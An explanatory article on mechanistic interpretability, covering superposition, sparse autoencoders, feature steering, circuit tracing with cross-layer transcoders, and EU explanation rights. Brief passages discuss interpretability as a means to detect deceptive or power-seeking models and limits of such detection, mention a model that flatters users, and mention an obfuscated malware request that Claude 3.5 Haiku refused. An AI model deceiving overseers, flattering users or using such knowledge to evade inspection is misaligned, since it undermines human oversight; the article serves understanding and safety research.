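# Can a map of neuron activity in a deployed language model explain why it gave a particular answer?

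## What it means to explain one answer of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the continuations are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody chooses the mechanisms this produces, and that in almost all cases nobody understands them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those mechanisms. They record the activity inside a network, work out what its parts respond to, and interfere with the parts to see what changes.

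Researchers now have catalogues of millions of such parts for some commercial models. It is much less clear that such a catalogue can explain why a model gave a particular answer, partly because "explain" and "answer" can each mean several things.

### One prompt, followed through a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its introductory example.

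Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. This prompt has about ten. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept for each token. Every layer reads the stream and changes it only by adding to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers added.

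The model alternates between attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. At "is", an attention layer computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The model produces its next token from the position of "is", and information about "Dallas" can reach that position only through attention. MLP layers then process each token separately, using many neurons.

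A neuron has a reading vector r, a writing vector w and an offset b, all of which stay fixed after training. If x is the residual stream at the current token, after a rescaling step that most models apply, the neuron's activation is a single number:

a = f(r · x + b)

The dot product r · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as r. The function f bends the outcome; in the simplest case it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The neuron then adds this vector to the residual stream:

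a × w

Many recent models use gated neurons, which have a second reading vector g and activation a = f(g · x) × (r · x). This activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs often go with different kinds of text, so researchers label each neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

After the last layer, the vector at "is" holds the sum of everything the model has added there. Call it h. The model stores one vector u(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also define it:

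ℓ(y) = h · u(y)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with each p(y) proportional to the exponential of ℓ(y). A program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

### Three sizes of decision

The smallest thing one can ask about is the choice of one token over another. Its usual measure is the logit difference, here ℓ(Austin) − ℓ(Houston). Softmax makes this equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 means that "Austin" is about twenty times as likely as "Houston". The measure has a second convenience. Since h is a sum, a neuron at the last position contributes directly

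a × w · (u(Austin) − u(Houston))

to the difference, give or take the final rescaling, and one can rank neurons by that number. The ranking misses whatever a neuron did by way of later layers or other tokens, which is where most of the labour of tracing goes. The rival token also matters more than one might expect. Austin against Houston is a question about why the model produced a capital and not some other Texan city. Austin against Sacramento is a question about Texas and California, and quite different units may settle it.

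A whole answer is a long series of such choices. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, but the explanations of those tokens can't be added in the same way, because every token becomes input for the next. A token's causes can also arise earlier in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found units for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. And a patient who asks why a 500-token answer recommends surgery wants the reason for a claim that the model could have worded in many ways, so no single logit difference captures it.

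The largest thing to explain is an action by an agent, a model that a surrounding program allows to use tools. The action is still text, such as a command that deletes a folder. But its causes may lie in a file that the agent opened an hour earlier, in the result of a previous command, or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The network may have run thousands of times between the cause and the command.

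### A map is not yet an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues identify two questions in research on large networks: why a model made a particular decision, and how it solves a general class of problems. A map helps answer the second question by describing what each unit responds to across many texts, with labels such as "Texas" for one unit and "say a capital" for another. Explaining a single output requires identifying which units produced it and how each acted on the next.

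A map of active units does not by itself explain an answer. Suppose a unit with a correct "Texas" label is active while the model processes the Dallas prompt. The unit might still have no effect on the answer, because the model could have memorised the sentence from its training data and reached "Austin" without using Texas. In this case, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut alongside it. A list of active units and their labels could not have distinguished the two.

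A partial map could in principle be enough to explain one output, because the explanation needs only the units that mattered for that output. But nobody knows beforehand whether the map includes those units.

### Why a single neuron seldom has a single meaning

Researchers first tried neurons, the seemingly natural units for a map, but soon found that some respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have found the same in brains, and that attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, are also polysemantic.

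The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed the idea using very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An example with three features and two neurons is enough to show how it works.

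Let the activation of neuron A be the horizontal axis of a plane and that of neuron B the vertical axis. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. To find out how active a feature is, a later layer takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's arrow. For two different arrows the dot product is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If only "Texas" is active, at strength 1, the readings are these:

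| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading when only "Texas" is active | Reading after a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |

The two readings of −0.5 are interference, because the features they correspond to are absent. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them, so the layer recovers "Texas" exactly, and two neurons have stored three concepts. But anyone who watches only neuron B will see it go up for poetry and down for tax law, and will struggle to label it.

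Storing features this way causes errors when several are active together. With "Texas" and "poetry" both at full strength, the readout for each is 0.5. If "poetry" is only at 0.4, its readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the threshold removes it. With all three features at full strength, the arrows cancel and both neurons are at zero. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks developed superposition when the features in the training data were sparse in this sense.

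Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it only as a partial cause of polysemanticity. It is still the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so that researchers can map features instead of neurons.

### Interventions, and the difference between faithful and plausible

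A unit is labeled "Texas" because it tends to be active when the text concerns Texas, which is only a correlation. To test whether the unit affected the answer, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its activity with zero or with its average over many texts, and see how the output changes. If the logit difference between "Austin" and "Houston" falls from 3 to 1, the unit was responsible for a good part of that difference. A null result is harder to interpret, because when either of two units would suffice, ablating one changes nothing even though both were contributing.

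Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with "Oakland" instead, copy a unit's activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, and check whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This has an advantage over setting the activation to zero, because the model produces the copied value in ordinary use.

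Lindsey and colleagues ran close variants of both tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they set the "Dallas" group of features to negative values, the model named other state capitals. When they did the same to the "say a capital" group, it produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to get from the city to the capital, but it does not establish that these features are the whole path.

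Evidence of this kind matters because an explanation can convince people without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match the computation that produced the answer. If asked why it said "Austin", a model will probably write that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This sounds right because a person would reason that way, whatever the network actually computed. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to chains of thought, which can give a reasonable-looking reason unrelated to the computation. Maps can also mislead, because researchers write the labels and a tidy story made of "Texas" and "capital" is easy to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems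 right, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

### What different people need from an explanation

A developer mostly wants to repair a model or predict its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues include among the field's goals monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms and forecasting its behaviour in new situations. An incomplete explanation is enough for these purposes if the repair holds. An auditor has to check someone else's claims, and so needs an explanation that outsiders can test, with an honest account of what it omits. European law has begun to provide for such checks. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, empowers the EU's AI Office to order operators to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, and to appoint outside auditors.

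A person affected by a decision needs a different kind of explanation, one they can safely act on. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old whom a bank's scoring model has refused a loan. The bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. With a complex model, both assumptions can be wrong even though the bank's statement was correct. The model in this example works on tables of figures, but a person scored by a language model would have the same need, and a list of neurons would not meet it.

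Article 86 of the EU AI Act makes that need a legal right. It covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) says the purpose is to let people exercise further rights, such as contesting the outcome. The deployer, here the bank, must provide the explanation, but it may well have no access to the model's activations.

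Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in the original text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 86*). The July amendment did not move that date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general application date unchanged. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the later date determines the right's practical reach. Systems already in use by then stay outside the Act's high-risk regime unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also repeats a 2017 warning from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even a correct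 account of what drove a decision explains little to someone who can neither use it to challenge the outcome nor get a mistake corrected.

### The question and five views of it

Can a partial map of the units inside a deployed model support a faithful explanation of one answer? Researchers defend five views.

- Learned features are the right units, and a large enough dictionary of them, together with attribution graphs that trace how they act on one another for a given prompt, can grow into reliable explanations.
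- The model's own neurons are readable enough, and an analysis that stays with them avoids the errors that a second, separately trained network brings in.
- A partial map can mislead about single answers, because the unmapped remainder may contain what settled the matter while the mapped part still makes a good story.
- Most practical questions need no whole map, only a targeted reading of the model's activations for one property at a time.
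- Explanations added after training will always be hard to trust, so developers should build models whose outputs pass through human-readable concepts from the start.

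## The view that learned features are the right map

Anthropic's interpretability team is the leading advocate of mapping learned features. It argues that if concepts are directions spread over many neurons, as in superposition, researchers should look for the directions themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using dictionary learning, an older technique for rewriting dense data as a sum of a few recurring components.

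Templeton and colleagues also have evidence that features are not just individual neurons. They compared each feature in a random sample with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They then had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict their activity on text it had not seen. Its predictions were considerably more accurate for the features.

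### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with two layers, which researchers train on activations recorded from the language model. The language model itself does not change. Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. The encoder computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary:

s_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

This has the same form as the formula for a simple neuron, with e_i as the reading vector and b_i as the offset. The difference is in the numbers. A dictionary can have millions of features, where the residual stream has perhaps several thousand entries. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features that came out above zero:

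x̂ = c + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + …

Here d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these vectors and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (s_1 |d_1| + s_2 |d_2| + …)

The squared term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation. The term after λ is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active feature. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and they would probably be as hard to label as neurons. The penalty includes |d_i|, the length of each feature's direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

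Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Templeton and colleagues treat the loss as a proxy for interpretability that has worked well in practice, but they admit that they wouldn't know how to tell whether they had balanced its two terms correctly.

Researchers label the features afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, and collect the passages on which a feature was most active, along with a sample of weaker cases. A person or a language model then writes down what the passages have in common. The resulting label is a guess that someone still has to test.

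### What the 2024 study found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Earlier dictionary work had used much smaller models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries. Many of the features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features left, roughly |
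|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three covered only the residual stream halfway through the model's layers. The team expected to find abstract concepts there, and working with the residual stream takes less compute than working with the MLP neurons. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured.

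The team checked labels on four features with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand activations of each against a scoring guide. Where a feature was strongly active, the text nearly always matched the label. Weak activity was less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

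This procedure tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It doesn't test whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues say they found much harder to measure. They tried the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature ranked first every time, but one famous landmark is an easy case. If a "fraud" feature is inactive while a model assesses an insurance claim, that is only weak evidence that the model did not represent fraud.

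The team also used steering to test whether features influence behaviour. They split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back unchanged and ran the later layers. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic released a public version, Golden Gate Claude. According to Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, it existed for only 24 hours and brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything.

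A feature for errors in computer code gives better evidence, because its effects are more specific. It was active on bugs in three programming languages and inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised it on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it well below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

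Anthropic concluded from results like these that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. That seems reasonable for the features in these demonstrations, but the team usually had to set a feature outside its observed range to get an interesting effect, perhaps because related features normally rise together and the team moved only one. Such an experiment shows how changing a feature can affect the model, but not whether that feature affected a particular ordinary answer.

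### Finding the features that mattered to one completion

Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet continues with "Sacramento", and the next most likely one-token capital is "Albany", so they studied the difference between the logits of the two.

They measured each feature's effect by ablation, which takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. Attribution is a faster estimate:

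attribution of feature i = s_i × (g · d_i)

The vector g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream. It gives the change in that difference for a tiny change in each entry of the stream. It only has to be calculated once for all the features. The method assumes that the later layers respond linearly, which they don't. Still, attribution and ablation correlated at about 0.81 on the Kobe Bryant prompt and one other, so the estimate was accurate enough to shortlist features.

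The five features with the largest ablation effects were labeled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". The researchers then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers features again ranked at the top, but "California" and "Los Angeles" now had little effect. This is consistent with the method picking out what matters to a question rather than everything connected with its subject.

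The same experiment gives a good reason not to treat the most active features as the model's reasons for its answer. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength of activity and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, and the correlation between activity and effect across the two prompts was 0.12.

Even the right five features don't explain why the model gave its answer. All five were measured at the same layer, and ablation showed only that each affected the final score. A reader can arrange them into a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento, but that order comes from the reader's knowledge of basketball. As far as this experiment shows, earlier layers could have produced "California" directly from Bryant's name, with the Lakers feature contributing along some other route.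 Anthropic made the same point in its announcement of the study, that people can know which representations a model has without knowing how it uses them.

Templeton and colleagues also call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, they sometimes found features for trivia questions or for places in general, which might steer the model towards naming some city. On some other prompts, they found only features close to the input words or to the output. They suspect that the interesting steps for those prompts happened before or after the middle layer.

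### What the dictionaries leave out

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Coverage depended heavily on how often a concept came up in the training data. A dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have that chance.

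This matters more for explaining individual answers than for surveying a model in general. Someone who asks why a model gave a certain answer often has an unusual case, such as a rare disease or an obscure contract clause, and those concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. But a model and a dictionary can also represent a thing by combining broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The information may then be there, though an analyst has to recognise the combination.

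These methods can't feasibly produce a complete dictionary. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of one, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. A dictionary for one layer may also capture only an unfinished version of a feature, because a model may build the feature up over several layers, including later ones. The team trained the dictionaries on ordinary text, with none of the conversations between a person and an assistant that a deployed model handles. They consider this last limit superficial, and some of their features did carry over to conversations and even to images.

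### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Other objections concern the features a dictionary does contain. The "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is a problem for the idea that features are the model's natural units, because the number of units depends on a dictionary size the researcher chose. It could also distort an explanation. If San Francisco mattered to an answer, its influence may be divided among eleven features, none of which ranks high enough for a researcher to notice.

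The usual reply is that dictionaries are like maps at different scales. The split features point in nearly the same direction as the original and stand for more specific versions of it, so the coarse map and the fine one can both be accurate. This fairly answers the charge that the features are arbitrary. To fix the diluted rankings, researchers can add up the effects of related features, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they treated several "Dallas" features as one group. The explanation then depends partly on which features they decide to group together.

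Absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letters of words, where the right label is always clear. They found features that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and were active on most such words, but not on a few, such as "short". On those words, a more specific feature carried the information about the letter instead.

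The loss function encourages this. Suppose the residual stream at "short" contains p + q, where p is the direction for "starts with S", q is the direction for "short", and the two are at right angles and have length 1. A dictionary that keeps the concepts apart needs both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points along p + q, it can rebuild the same vector alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged version, in which the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short".

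The label check on Claude 3 Sonnet would not reveal this fault, because every passage that activates the "starts with S" feature does contain a word starting with S. An analyst who ablated the feature while the model was spelling "short" would see no change and might conclude that the model had not used the first letter.

Defenders can reply that absorption loses no information, since the "short" feature still contains the letter, but this doesn't help a person who is reading labels. They can also reply that absorption is a product of one training objective, which researchers can change, and this approach has led to some progress.

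### Newer dictionaries and curved features

Several variants have replaced plain autoencoders of the 2024 kind. One early reason was shrinkage. The training penalty grows with a feature's strength, so plain autoencoders systematically underestimate how active features are. TopK autoencoders, which OpenAI scaled up in 2024, drop this penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. JumpReLU autoencoders, which Google DeepMind introduced the same year, give each feature its own threshold and penalise the number of active features instead of their strengths. Neither change removes absorption, which Chanin and colleagues also found in JumpReLU autoencoders.

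In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues presented Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. A "starts with S" feature in the smallest dictionary then has to be active on "short", because the specialised feature isn't in that dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption but somewhat worse reconstruction. Google DeepMind used this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2, the set of dictionaries it released in December 2025 for its open Gemma 3 models. Anthropic's tracing work has moved to transcoders, which model what an MLP layer computes.

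These variants still treat a feature as a straight direction with a strength. Templeton and colleagues thought it plausible that some features have more dimensions. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last break, and as the count rises, this representation moves along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each dictionary feature is active over a range of counts, and the overlapping ranges together cover the curve.

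A list of those features is accurate, but it describes one continuous quantity as several separate concepts, and the curve makes it much easier to understand how the model compares the current count with the line width. Nobody knows how much of a large model works this way. Counts, dates and positions are natural candidates, while the model may well represent a person or a city as a single direction.

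### The larger hope and its target date

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared what this work might lead to with an MRI scan. Developers would examine a finished model and have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In his own, looser forecast, he said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner.

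Amodei acknowledged that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the 30 million features he counted for Claude 3 Sonnet. The actual gap is wider, because 30 million is roughly the size of the largest dictionary, and only about 12 million of its features were live.

Detecting problems reliably is also different from explaining an answer. A scan could show that a model tends to flatter its users without showing why it praised one person's business plan. Anthropic has also offered hope of explaining individual answers. Its information sheet for businesses describes a future "audit trail" that would show how a given output arose, and Amodei mentioned mortgage assessments as a case where the lack of explanations legally prevents the use of models.

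In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still counts the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it. Since the 2025 essay, Anthropic's more concrete commitments have been narrower than reliable detection. Its *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of using interpretability in its pre-release safety assessments by 1 October 2026, in a way that adds meaningful information beyond tests of behaviour. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in this part of the goal and high confidence in the rest, and it warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be ready by the model's release.

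On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the whole goal in its existing form, to reconsider which goals do most for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include such evidence. In the update, Anthropic didn't say how often that evidence revealed something that behavioural tests had missed, and it didn't mention the 2027 target. The post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects the argument, which its author once accepted, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The author later added that the post was meant to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception, which is a stronger claim than Amodei's essay explicitly makes.

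## How a feature map becomes a trace of one answer

The features that Templeton and colleagues found behind "Sacramento" all came from one layer, so their experiment could not show how the model got from Kobe Bryant to California. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for recovering such steps. For a single prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active unit contributed to later units and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. The companion paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, studies Claude 3.5 Haiku and includes the Dallas example.

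### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in a model as a list of features. Tracing how features at one layer produce features at another is difficult because each neuron in the MLP layers between them applies a nonlinear function to its input. The same increase in a "Dallas" feature could push one neuron over its threshold and leave another at zero, depending on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, so researchers can replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's features.

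Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, or CLTs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as a neuron does, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x is the residual stream at the feature's own layer, its strength is

a_i = JumpReLU(e_i · x)

where e_i is the reading vector and JumpReLU turns any value below the feature's threshold into zero. The feature has a separate writing vector d_i,m for each layer m that it can write to. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer m adds up the contributions of all the features from the first layer to layer m:

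ŷ_m = a_1 d_1,m + a_2 d_2,m + …

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it mostly discourages having many features active at once.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes the graphs shorter. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information or later additions will drown it out. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time the model does this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, and the CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it leaves out the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the per-layer graph. If they also reinforce each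 other in the original model, the CLT graph gets that part of the mechanism wrong.

The team trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer research model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These totals cover all layers, whereas each dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only one. The research model's largest CLT had about 88 features active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest CLT had three times as many features in total but was less accurate, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

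Substituting all the CLT's features for the neurons gives a replacement model, in which the attention layers work as before. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the best replacement for its 18-layer research model picked the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, since each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the research model is relatively small.

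### Making the copy exact for one prompt

A model that picks a different token from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. They then freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each position gives to earlier tokens, and the numbers the model divides the residual stream by to rescale it. Finally, at every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate as a constant. An attribution graph shows these constants as error nodes.

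With these corrections, all the activations and logits match the original model's exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. If the CLT were useless, the outputs would still match, but the error nodes would contain nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

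The real benefit of freezing is that it makes the interactions between features linear. The input to any feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and its size is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature on this prompt. The effective weight w(s→t) is how much each unit of that strength changes the target's input, counting only influence that doesn't pass through other features. If the influence runs only through the residual stream, the weight is the dot product of the target's reading vector with the sum of the source's writing vectors for the layers in between. If the source and target belong to different tokens, attention has to carry the information, so the calculation also includes how each attention head transforms a vector and how strongly the head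 attended to the source's token.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its effective weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the only other edges into "say Austin" are 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.5 from a "Dallas" feature and 1 from an error node, its total input is 5. An edge is negative when one feature suppresses another.

Researchers start from the token they want to explain and work backwards, running one backward pass through the model for each target node. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features, so they often limit the graph to the most influential ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, kept the top 7,500 because the rest were unlikely to matter and larger graphs barely fit in memory.

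### How much of the influence comes from error nodes

An edge measures one step, but most features act on the answer through others. To measure this indirect influence, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the target's total input. In the example, "say Austin" gets 0.4 of its input from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital", 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from the error node. They multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. With all the shares in a matrix A, the total influence is

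B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the "Austin" logit, then "Texas" has an influence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on the answer along this path. Taking absolute values has the side effect that a feature which worked against the answer ranks as high as one that favoured it equally strongly.

Ameisen and colleagues use this to calculate two scores. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on the influential nodes. "Say Austin" would score 0.8. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It is stricter because the gaps accumulate. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at every step, 64% of the influence is explained after two steps back and 51%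 after three.

In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, made with the largest CLT, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output originated in error nodes. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Newer designs have improved completeness more than the replacement score, which is the stricter measure. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), whose method lets the layers share one budget of active features, reports an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompts and dictionaries differ, but error nodes still account for a large share of the influence.

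Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, Ameisen and colleagues tried to find out what had triggered the refusal. They couldn't, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Critics distrust partial maps mainly because an error node can contain whatever determined the answer.

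Graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model made up an answer would require knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method only works if someone already suspects what is missing.

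### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asked the model to finish an acronym, they give the results of several settings, with the removed nodes counted as error:

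| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in a 27-node graph at a glance, but it omits almost half of the weighted input. The 236-node graph includes more of the computation but would take far longer to understand.

Researchers therefore simplify further by grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for a different spelling or context of the word. Only the initial D mattered here, so the team treated the three as one unit. They grouped features by hand because the automatic methods they tried could not produce all the groups they needed. Some groups include features that also have other meanings. For example,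 one feature in a "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

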